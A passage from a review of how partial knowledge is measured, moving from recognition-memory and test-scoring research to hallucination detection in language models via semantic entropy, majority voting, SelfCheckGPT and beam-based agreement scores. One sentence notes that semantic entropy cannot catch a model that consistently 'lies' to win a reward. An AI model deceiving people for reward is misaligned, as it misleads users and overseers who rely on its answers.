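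Above-chance second choices rule out the model in which only the right option can trigger detection, but the partial information they reveal may come in a few coarse steps rather than fine degrees. In 1963 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a model with only two states, "detected" and "not detected", in which a wrong option can also trigger detection. Suppose a studied word triggers detection half the time and each new word a fifth of the time, and people rank detected words above the rest and otherwise guess. With three words, one of them studied, first choices are right 51% of the time, and when the first choice is wrong, the second is right 56% of the time. If more study raises the studied word's detection rate to 80%, these figures rise to 69% and 70%. In *The ignored alternative*, Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) found that Luce's model fitted the ranking data about as well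 as the standard graded model.

Rankings and confidence ratings can also lead to different conclusions about memory. In 2015 Kellen and Klauer used data from nine earlier experiments to examine how confident people were when they wrongly called a studied word new. If evidence is graded, people should be less confident in this mistake when they have studied the word three times. McAdoo, Key and Gronlund, in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, explain that this analysis favoured all-or-none memory, perhaps because ranking encourages people to use faint differences that they ignore when they rate their confidence. In their own experiments, confidence ratings showed graded evidence when the new words were similar in meaning to the studied ones, such as "chair" after "table", but all-or-none evidence when they were dissimilar. The choice of wrong options therefore affects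 what a test can detect.

Errors also differ in how easily people correct them. In 2018 Starns, Dubé and Frelinger had people judge whether they had studied each of a series of single words, then paired each misjudged word with one they had judged correctly and asked which of the two they had studied. People chose correctly less often when the original error had been fast. One explanation is that fast errors come from strongly misleading memories, which mislead people again, while slower errors more often come from memories that only slightly favored the wrong answer. But the participants knew that each pair contained a misjudged word, and about half said they had used their earlier response times as a clue to which word they had misjudged.

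*Does speed of recognition predict two-alternative forced-choice performance?* (Voormann, Rothe-Wulf and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the experiment with 130 people in each of two conditions. The team included both Starns and sceptics of his explanation. Fast errors predicted worse choices even in the condition that removed the hints about earlier errors. People can therefore be wrong because they have misleading information, not just because they lack information, and a second attempt is then less likely to help.

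### Giving credit for partial knowledge

On a multiple-choice test, a student who can rule out two of four options and then guesses wrong gets the same mark as one who knows nothing. Coombs, Milholland and Womer (1956), in *The Assessment of Partial Knowledge*, studied a remedy now called elimination scoring, in which students cross out every option they believe is wrong. With four options, they gain one point for each wrong option they cross out and lose three if they cross out the right answer.

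If a student thinks an option has probability p of being right, crossing it out changes the score on average by

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

This is positive only when p is below one quarter, so a student who wants the highest score should cross out only the options that seem less likely to be right than a blind guess. Crossing out options at random earns zero points on average.

Consider two well-calibrated students with the probabilities from the earlier example of partial knowledge: 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 for one, and 0.5, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 for the other. Ordinary marking gives them the same average score. Under elimination scoring, the first student crosses out two options and averages 1.6 points out of 3, while the second crosses out three and averages 1.0.

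Elimination scoring also separates ignorance from false belief. A student who has no idea which of four cities is Australia's capital can cross out none of them and score 0. A student who is sure it is Sydney crosses out Canberra and the other two cities, and scores −1. However, cautious students may cross out too few answers, so the score partly reflects willingness to take risks.

The scheme also treats all distractors alike, although ruling out Toronto takes less knowledge than ruling out Sydney. Bock (1972), in *Estimating Item Parameters and Latent Ability*, introduced a method that lets each distractor count differently. His nominal response model gives the probability that a person of ability θ chooses option k as

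P(k | θ) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options. The number cₖ reflects how popular an option is in general, and aₖ reflects how its appeal changes with ability. Researchers estimate both from many people's answers to a whole test. If one distractor has a higher a than another, its share of the wrong answers grows as ability rises.

For example, suppose the values of a for Canberra, Sydney and Toronto are 1, 0 and −1, and the values of c are 0, 0.7 and −0.7. The model then predicts these choices:

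| Ability θ | Canberra | Sydney | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| 0 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| 1 | 55% | 41% | 4% |

Suppose a test taker is equally likely to have an ability of −1 or 1. The probability that they have the higher ability falls from 50% to 43% if they answer "Sydney", and to 9% if they answer "Toronto". Ordinary marking would record the same error in both cases.

*Information in Wrong Responses to the Raven Progressive Matrices* (Thissen, 1976) applied the model to a test of reasoning with visual patterns and found that it measured lower-scoring pupils more precisely than right-or-wrong marking did. High scorers make fewer errors, so their choice of wrong answers provides less information.

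The nominal response model replaces an expert's opinion about which errors are sensible with evidence about who makes them. Researchers have since applied it to language models. "Ability" in the model is whatever the test as a whole measures, so if students can pass by memorising facts, the distractors it links to high ability will be the ones that good memorisers choose. The values of a and c also describe only the people who took the test, and another group could make the same errors for different reasons.

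### Koriat's model of confidence

Confidence may itself depend on a kind of agreement. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposed that a person choosing between two answers brings several considerations to mind, such as memories, associations and hunches, and picks the answer that most of them favour. The more the considerations agree, the more confident the person feels. If a share s of them supports the chosen answer, Koriat measures their consistency as

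1 − √(s(1 − s))

This is 0.5 when the considerations are evenly split and 1 when they all favor the same answer. AI researchers use a similar name for majority voting, but Koriat's samples are considerations in one person's mind, which nobody observes directly.

Koriat also assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. Suppose 70% of the pool supports one answer, and each person samples seven considerations at random and chooses the answer that most of them support. Then 87% of people will choose the favoured answer, with an average of 74% of their sampled considerations supporting it. For people who choose the other answer, the average support is only 61%. People who give the more common answer should therefore be more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

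Experiments supported this prediction on general-knowledge questions and on perceptual judgements, such as which of two lines is longer. People were more confident when they gave the answer that most others gave. People who answered the same question several times were also more confident when they gave their own most frequent answer. On most questions the common answer was right, so confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. But on questions that most people got wrong, people were more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

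If Koriat's model is correct, a person's second answer to a question may add little information beyond their stated confidence, because both depend on the same pool of considerations. This may not be true of language models, because training can change what a model writes about its certainty without changing how much its answers vary.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide when choosing between two people's answers. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired people who had answered separately and used the more confident person's answer from each pair. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right and reduced it on questions that most people got wrong.

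## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

Koriat had to infer what people sample in their minds before they answer, whereas researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly and read its replies. Free-text replies rarely match word for word, so researchers must decide which ones mean the same thing before they can measure agreement.

### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy as a solution. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised the method and tested it more widely. In this literature, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support.

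The method samples several answers to a question, typically ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts either one must also accept the other. Either a small model trained to judge entailment or a general-purpose language model can decide this. The model has to consider the question too, because "Paris" alone is not a statement, but in reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

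The next step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The last step computes the entropy of the totals:

semantic entropy = − Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over every group c

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, if the logarithms are natural.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a model that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three answers about the capital of France. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 nats. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the first two mean the same thing and form one group with a probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. In the earlier invented example about Australia's capital, the entropy is 1.72 nats over strings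 and 0.81 over meanings (counting the leftover 5% as one answer).

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers estimate semantic entropy from the sample. To offset the effect of length, Farquhar and colleagues use the average log probability per token instead of the total. The group totals are then no longer true probabilities and could exceed 1, so the researchers rescale them to add up to 1. They acknowledge that this correction for length has some practical success but little theoretical justification. They also changed the 2023 formula, which averages −ln P(c) over the groups and so gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the older formula gives 1.20 nats and the newer one 0.33. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic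 entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford research group behind both papers, reports that the change gave much better results. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objects that the 2023 paper introduced the measure "without proper theoretical grounding", and derives it from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classification.

Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also devised a version that only counts samples. It replaces each group's probability with its share of the answers. Suppose that ten replies about Australia's capital include six that name Canberra in various wordings, three that name Sydney and one that names Melbourne. The estimate is

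−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with ten different meanings would give 2.30. In the 2024 experiments, the counting version worked about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

Small samples tend to make the estimate too low. With the invented model, the counting version would average about 0.70 nats over many sets of ten answers, compared with the true value of 0.81, partly because a meaning with a probability of 0.05 is missing from 60% of those sets. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that both versions underestimate semantic entropy and that a newer estimator corrects the bias.

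### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four sizes of OPT, a family of openly available models, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions about short passages from CoQA. They counted an answer as correct if enough of its wording matched the reference answer. The largest model answered 50.6% of the trivia questions and 82.3% of the passage questions correctly.

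On trivia, ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on the passage questions. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66, so the count alone did nearly as well on trivia. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy also outperformed the entropy of the strings and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct. It worked best at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

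Farquhar and colleagues used six newer models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 400 questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the collections come with passages that contain the answers, but they left these out because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question they sampled ten answers to measure the entropy and one more at a very low temperature to stand for the model's best answer, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, the scores were:

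| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's verdict on its answer | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

These results show the value of grouping answers by meaning, but they provide less evidence about whether alternatives are more informative than confidence in the top answer. None of the four scores is the probability of the top answer. The model's verdict was not a pure measure of confidence either, because the model saw its own sampled alternatives before it judged the answer. Later studies compared the two more directly.

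Farquhar and colleagues also limit their claim to "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a misconception, because it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or because its reasoning fails systematically. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

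The AUROC figures count mistakes of every type, so the paper treats them as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. It also argues that arbitrary errors must make up a large share of the total, because semantic entropy outperformed the classifier trained on internal states, which could in principle detect the other types too. This argument is only suggestive, because a simple classifier trained on a few hundred questions might miss many errors it could in principle detect.

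### Longer passages

Two versions of a biography can agree on some claims and differ on others. If each sentence were sampled again, one version might describe the person's family and the next their job, which would look like disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography into separate claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. The original model then gave three new answers to each question. Each claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the six questions.

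They tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The counting version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, either directly or after showing it the sampled answers. Writing good questions was the hardest part, and poor ones caused most of the errors. This use of questions is a small step towards testing consistency across questions, but all six questions concern the same claim, so the score doesn't measure whether the claims in a biography are consistent with each other.

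### Sensible and silly alternatives get the same score

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 60% of the time and with "Lyon" and "Marseille" 20% of the time each. Its semantic entropy is about 0.95 nats. A second model that answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "banana" and "Tuesday" 20% of the time each has the same semantic entropy, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not the content of the answers.

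In the sotorasib example, KRAS G12C and G12D are two mutations of the same protein, so a model that alternates between them has most of the answer. If it alternated between G12C and "aspirin" in the same proportions, its semantic entropy would be the same. Semantic entropy could still predict errors well, which was its purpose, but it does not measure how plausible the answers are.

### Graded similarity

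Several later measures replace the choice between "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) give the example of the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", to which the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. They score the similarity of every pair of sampled answers from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that one entails the other. They then treat the answers as points in a network and use the scores as the strengths of the links between them.

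The simplest measure Lin and colleagues use is the average distance between answers, where distance is 1 minus similarity. The average includes each answer's distance from itself, which is zero. Suppose ten samples contain "Olympia" six times, "Greece" three times and "Corinth" once. If different answers have no similarity, the average distance is 0.54. If "Olympia" and "Greece" have a similarity of 0.5, it falls to 0.36. The same network also gives each answer its own score, which is its average similarity to all ten. With the 0.5 similarity, this is 0.75 for "Olympia" and 0.10 for "Corinth". Lin and colleagues call a score for the whole question uncertainty and a score for one answer confidence. They found that confidence was better at predicting whether a particular answer was correct.

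A second measure estimates the number of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network (its graph Laplacian). The estimate equals the number of groups if the answers fall into completely separate groups, but it can be a fraction if the groups partly overlap. A third measure gives each answer coordinates and calculates its distance from the centre. The three measures performed similarly, and the choice between them mattered less than how similarity was scored. In one test with 20 samples per question, a LLaMA model's accuracy was 62% on all the trivia questions and around 90% on the half with the lowest uncertainty.

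One of their examples shows why the type of similarity matters. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These don't contradict one another, so a score based on the absence of contradiction indicated low uncertainty. A score based on entailment indicated high uncertainty, since none of the answers follows from another. But even that score reflects only how the answers differ, so the flock of birds raises it no more than a reasonable alternative would.

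Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, put the similarities between answers into a matrix, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and their similarity is s. In the simplest version of the method, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats when s is 0, as with semantic entropy, 0.56 when s is 0.5, and 0 when s is 1. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping of the answers.

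Across 60 combinations of model and question set, their best versions usually did better than semantic entropy. With the largest LLaMA 2 chat model, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia and from 0.62 to 0.76 on arithmetic. They attribute the gain to answers that are similar but not strictly equivalent, which semantic entropy puts in separate groups. If so, the improvement may come mostly from handling near-synonyms and partial answers better, not from recognising sensible alternatives. For the same model, they also found that the model's own verdict beat semantic entropy on four of the five question sets, although it did clearly worse in Farquhar and colleagues' averages. The results differ possibly because they grouped answers with a small entailment model, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5.

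Semantic density, from Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, scores a particular answer by how close it is to the other likely ones:

density of an answer = Σ pᵢkᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the length-adjusted probability of comparison answer i, and kᵢ is its similarity to the answer in question. Equivalent answers are assigned 1, irrelevant ones ½ and contradictory ones 0. An entailment model estimates the probability of each relation, and kᵢ is the average of the three values weighted by these probabilities. Qiu and Miikkulainen generate the comparison answers with a version of beam search that encourages variety. Their score had the highest AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of seven models and four question sets.

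However, the formula gives an odd result for the Paris example. "Lyon" contradicts "Paris" as an answer to the question, so their similarity is 0. An entailment model might also classify "banana" as contradicting "Paris", or it might classify it as irrelevant.

| Other answers, 20% each | Semantic entropy | Semantic density of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon and Marseille, judged contradictory | 0.95 | 0.6 |
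| banana and Tuesday, judged contradictory | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| banana and Tuesday, judged irrelevant | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The silly alternatives either make no difference or make "Paris" look safer. Kernel language entropy could have the same problem, because Nikitin and colleagues also give irrelevant answers half the weight of equivalent ones and give contradictory answers no weight.

A more general measure of similarity would probably place Lyon nearer than "banana" to Paris, but it would be worse at measuring agreement. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in correct answers, such as replacing Paris with Madrid. A standard sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. One similarity score can't measure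 both agreement and plausibility well, because Paris and Madrid should be far apart when we measure agreement but close when we measure plausibility, since both are capital cities.

An answer's similarity to the other answers is different from its plausibility. "Lightning" and "arson" are both plausible explanations for a fire but have little in common, whereas "banana" and "plantain" are similar but equally implausible as capitals of France. Judging plausibility requires comparing each alternative with the question.

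### Majority voting and SelfCheckGPT

Agreement can also help choose an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 replies to each question, and took the most common final answer. They expected correct reasoning to tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes would lead to different ones.

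In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions took different routes to the correct answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, majority voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on a set of algebra problems, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on a set of science questions. These models are now old, but majority voting is still the standard example of how alternative answers can improve the top one.

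Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probability of each line of reasoning could help select an answer. Weighting the votes by probability per token gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than simple counting, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. With a version of GPT-3, choosing the single most probable solution helped much less than voting. Beam search also did worse than voting. On the algebra problems, a smaller model got 16.1% right with the top-ranked of ten beam candidates and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to beam candidates being too similar.

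This is good evidence that agreement contains information that the probability of one written solution lacks. But the share of votes for an answer also estimates the answer's total probability, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to it. For a model that reasons before it answers, agreement is therefore a measure of top-answer confidence, and the contrast between agreement and confidence partly disappears. Wang and colleagues found that the share of agreeing samples was closely related to accuracy and suggested using it to detect uncertainty.

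The vote counts only final answers, so an answer can win despite poor reasoning. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM correctly answered no in two samples but cited population figures that were not quite right. Simple voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Wang and colleagues thought it could extend to open text given a good test of whether two answers agree. Semantic entropy later used such a test.

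*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is a method for finding false sentences in a model's passage without consulting an outside source. It samples more passages from the same prompt and checks how well they support each sentence of the original. If the original gives a date of birth and the other passages give several different ones, the sentence is suspect.

*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes several ways SelfCheckGPT compares the passages, including measuring how similar their wording is, checking whether they give the same answers to questions, using an entailment model, and asking a language model directly. Asking a language model worked best but took a lot of computation. *LUQ* (2024) points out that the entailment version compares the original only with the other samples, not the samples with one another. It therefore measures confidence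 in one response, not the spread of them all. SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, in which annotators had labelled each sentence for accuracy. It detected false sentences better than the baselines, some of which used token probabilities. But a sentence can mix true and false claims, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues later split their biographies into single claims.

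### Errors in grouping

All these methods depend on deciding correctly whether answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 answers they labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on the passage questions. Its errors can make a language model look more or less certain than it is.

In one case from the 2024 paper, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The reference answer was just the year, but the program put the two answers in separate groups and so treated a correct answer as a likely confabulation. In another case, which OATML describes, the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. Whether the answers in either pair are equivalent depends on what the person asking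 wants to know. Someone who asks for the exact date of an event would want "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups.

Hoche and colleagues found larger problems when answers differed in length. They collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and a standard entailment model gave them an average similarity of 0.29. If a program splits ten answers with the same meaning into groups of six and four, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats when it should be 0. An entailment model can also judge that A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C. Since the program compares each new answer with only one member of a group, the result can then depend on the order of the answers.

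To reduce these errors, Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise whether two answers state the same fact. They sampled answers from a model, had another model mark them as right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. Existing agreement measures did better with this encoder in 120 of 126 tests, and the best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. Poor comparison of answers therefore explains some of the apparent weakness of agreement as a sign of correctness. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that grouping answers with general-purpose encoders works nearly as well as using the entailment model, which seems to conflict with Hoche and colleagues' results for Paris and Madrid. A possible explanation is that grouping depends on which answers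 are relatively close, so it can work even when every pair has a high similarity.

### The cost of sampling

Ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and comparing them adds more. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and an entailment model has to check each pair in both directions. Comparing each answer with only one member of every group usually avoids many of these checks. OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times the computation of a plain answer and suggests five samples are usually enough. Lin and colleagues got useful results with three, and Qiu and Miikkulainen found four were enough in most cases. For majority voting, Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which give most of the benefit of 40.

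Yarin Gal, the 2024 paper's senior author, told the University of Oxford that this was "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. His view is easier to accept for short answers than for long ones. With six questions per claim and three new answers to each, the 150 claims in the biographies required 2,700 extra answers. For a model that writes pages of reasoning before each reply, even five samples can take a lot of computation.

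## Tests of agreement against top-answer confidence

A model computes the probability of its top answer while generating it, but measuring agreement requires sampling more answers. The extra sampling is worthwhile only if agreement predicts errors better than that probability does. Whether it does depends a good deal on which agreement score researchers choose and how they decide which answers are correct.

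### Beam candidates in place of samples

Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, compared both kinds of score and varied where the alternatives came from. They used six question sets: two with no supporting text, two with passages that contain the answers, and two with multiple-choice options. They tested the base and instruction-trained ("instruct") versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B.

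One objection to sampling is that short answers repeat. When a model's answer to a trivia question was two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of ten samples repeated an earlier one. Repeats show that an answer is probable, but the model has already computed that probability. Beam search instead returns ten different answers with their exact probabilities, which contain more information than ten samples with duplicates. It also returns the same list every time.

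The simplest score in the paper is dissimilarity, which measures how much the alternatives differ on average from the top answer (here the greedy one). For beam candidates the formula is much like the one for semantic density:

dissimilarity = Σ wᵢ(1 − sᵢ), with wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i and sᵢ is its similarity to the top answer, as estimated by an entailment model. The weights wᵢ stop an improbable candidate from counting as much as a probable one.

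In the invented example about Australia's capital, the greedy answer is "The capital is Canberra", and answers that don't name Canberra have 37% of the probability. Suppose beam search returns the six complete answers listed earlier. Together they have 95% of the probability, and the three that name Sydney have 32%. If two answers count as either the same or completely different, weighting the answers by probability gives a dissimilarity of 0.32/0.95, or 0.34. Weighting them equally would give 0.50. Six random samples would give 0.37 on average, but a typical set would be off by about 0.20.

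Beam candidates have a different weakness, which is that they leave out every answer not on the list. If the list holds a share m of the probability, the error this causes is

error = (1 − m) × gap

where the gap is the difference in average dissimilarity between answers on the list and answers off it. Random samples have no such bias, but M of them typically miss by σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beams are more accurate whenever m is above 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 84% for ten candidates.

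Holding 84% of the probability doesn't quite guarantee that ten beams are more accurate than ten samples, though the paper treats it as a guarantee. The formula sets σ to ½, its highest possible value, and samples are more accurate when σ is lower. Suppose ten beams hold 85% of the probability and all agree with the top answer, while every other answer disagrees. The beams are then off by 0.15, while ten samples are typically off by only 0.11. A threshold of M/(M + 1), or 91% for ten candidates, covers every case. Even the 84% condition held for only 22.7% of trivia questions with Gemma 3 4B base, so for most questions the theory doesn't determine which method is better.

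### Results on six models

Fadeeva and colleagues judged each score mainly by its prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the answers with the worst scores. This improvement is divided by the improvement from a perfect ordering, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and a negative value is worse than random.

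In the AUROC example, three of the five answers were right, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two were wrong, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Accuracy starts at 60%. Discarding the least confident answers one at a time gives accuracies of 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%, and the gains over 60% add up to 102 percentage points. A perfect ordering would give 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, for a total gain of 135 points. The ratio of the first total to the second is about 0.75.

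The next table gives the ratios averaged over the six question sets. The score in the last row is beam dissimilarity multiplied by the negative log probability of the top answer.

| Score | Llama base | Llama instruct | Gemma base | Gemma instruct | Qwen base | Qwen instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer's probability | .410 | .344 | .471 | .292 | .376 | .289 |
| Semantic entropy | .414 | .376 | .401 | .293 | .319 | .299 |
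| Dissimilarity, ten samples | .505 | .379 | .630 | .206 | .477 | .327 |
| Dissimilarity, ten beams | .543 | .417 | .650 | .252 | .478 | .355 |
| Beam dissimilarity and probability combined | .521 | .426 | .615 | .345 | .473 | .347 |

Semantic entropy did no better overall than the probability of the top answer. It was slightly ahead on four models and clearly behind on two, and it averaged .350 over the six, compared with .364 for probability. Beam dissimilarity did much better, averaging .449, and beat probability on every model except Gemma instruct. The paper gives margins of roughly .02 to .07 on these figures, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

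The two agreement scores may differ partly because semantic entropy scores the question, while dissimilarity scores one answer. This distinction also mattered in Lin and colleagues' tests. Greedy decoding occasionally produces an answer that the model rarely gives when sampled. If nine of ten samples are "Canberra" but the greedy answer is "Sydney", semantic entropy is low even though the answer under test is wrong. Dissimilarity is about 0.9, because it compares the samples with that answer.

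Dissimilarity, like the vote share in majority voting, is close to a measure of top-answer confidence. If every similarity is 1 or 0, one minus the dissimilarity is the share of the listed answers' total probability that belongs to answers with the same meaning as the top answer. In the Canberra example this share is 0.66, near the true 0.63, while the greedy string alone has a probability of 0.168. Much of the gain from .410 to .543 on Llama base could therefore come from measuring confidence over meanings instead of strings. That calculation needs the alternatives but doesn't use their plausibility.

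The model's verdict on whether its answer was true did very poorly here, with ratios between −.114 and .110. This is surprising because the verdict beat semantic entropy on most question sets in Nikitin and colleagues' results. The contrast shows how much the verdict's performance depends on the model and the prompt.

Training to follow instructions lowered both kinds of score. It also reduced the advantage of beam dissimilarity over probability from .133 to .073 on Llama and from .102 to .066 on Qwen. On Gemma, beam dissimilarity went from .179 above probability to .040 below it. The results for base models therefore probably overstate how much agreement adds in everyday use. But the combined score beat probability on all six models, including Gemma instruct, which is good evidence that agreement provides some information that the probability of one string doesn't.

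Replacing samples with beams improved all five consistency scores on all six models, although the gain was sometimes tiny. The advantage was greatest for very short answers and nearly disappeared at about seven tokens, where samples repeat less often. On trivia, three to five beams gave most of the benefit. Beam search requires access to the model's probabilities, and the tests covered only short answers.

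### When the most probable answer is a bad one

Beam search is designed to find probable answers, but machine translation research has shown that the most probable output can be useless. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. The number of possible translations is enormous, but adding a token to a translation always lowers its probability. A search can therefore drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far, and still be sure to find the most probable translation.

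For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, because it failed to find the most probable one for more than half of the sentences. These failures led to better scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Beam search scored 30.3, and exact search scored 2.1.

The empty translation can be the most probable single output even when its probability is low. Suppose a long sentence has 10,000 good translations that share 99.9% of the probability equally, while the empty translation has 0.1%. Each good translation has a probability of about 0.01%, so the empty one is ten times as probable as any of them. Random sampling would still produce it only once in a thousand attempts on average.

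Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found roughly this pattern by drawing 1,000 samples for each sentence. When the samples included an empty translation, it appeared only about 1.2 times on average. The output of beam search was also often rare. It appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the test sentences between English and German, and for fewer than 9% between English and Nepali or Sinhala. They concluded that the most probable translation has so little of the total probability that it is close to arbitrary, and that the fault lies at least partly in searching for it rather than in the model.

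To fix this, they sampled 30 translations and chose the one most similar on average to the others, which is a version of agreement for long text. An empty translation isn't chosen because it doesn't resemble the others. This method scored 28.8 on the test sentences using METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search scored 28.6. It did better than beam search for the languages with little training data but worse between English and German.

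A language model's most probable reply can be a bad one. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the most probable reply to each of 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, that reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. They argue that even a perfectly trained model would have a bad output as its most probable reply if a tiny fraction of its training data consisted of a few repeated bad outputs, because good replies are so varied that each one is rare. When LLaMA's most probable reply was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer.

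That suggests beam candidates are reasonably safe for the short factual questions in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, and riskier for explanations or essays. A silly alternative is better evidence of poor understanding if the model would give it fairly often. A search for ten candidates returns ten even if the model gives the first nearly all the probability, so a silly answer in tenth place may have a probability of one in a million. Watson's displayed list had a similar weakness, because it always showed three answers.

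### Steering towards different meanings

Another way to avoid repeats is to make the model produce answers that differ in meaning. Qiu and Miikkulainen did this with a form of beam search that rewards variety. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* presents a method that starts from one answer and uses an entailment model to find the tokens whose replacement would change the meaning most. The method then substitutes another token to which the language model assigns a reasonably high probability, and lets the model finish the answer. Given "The capital is Canberra", it should replace "Canberra".

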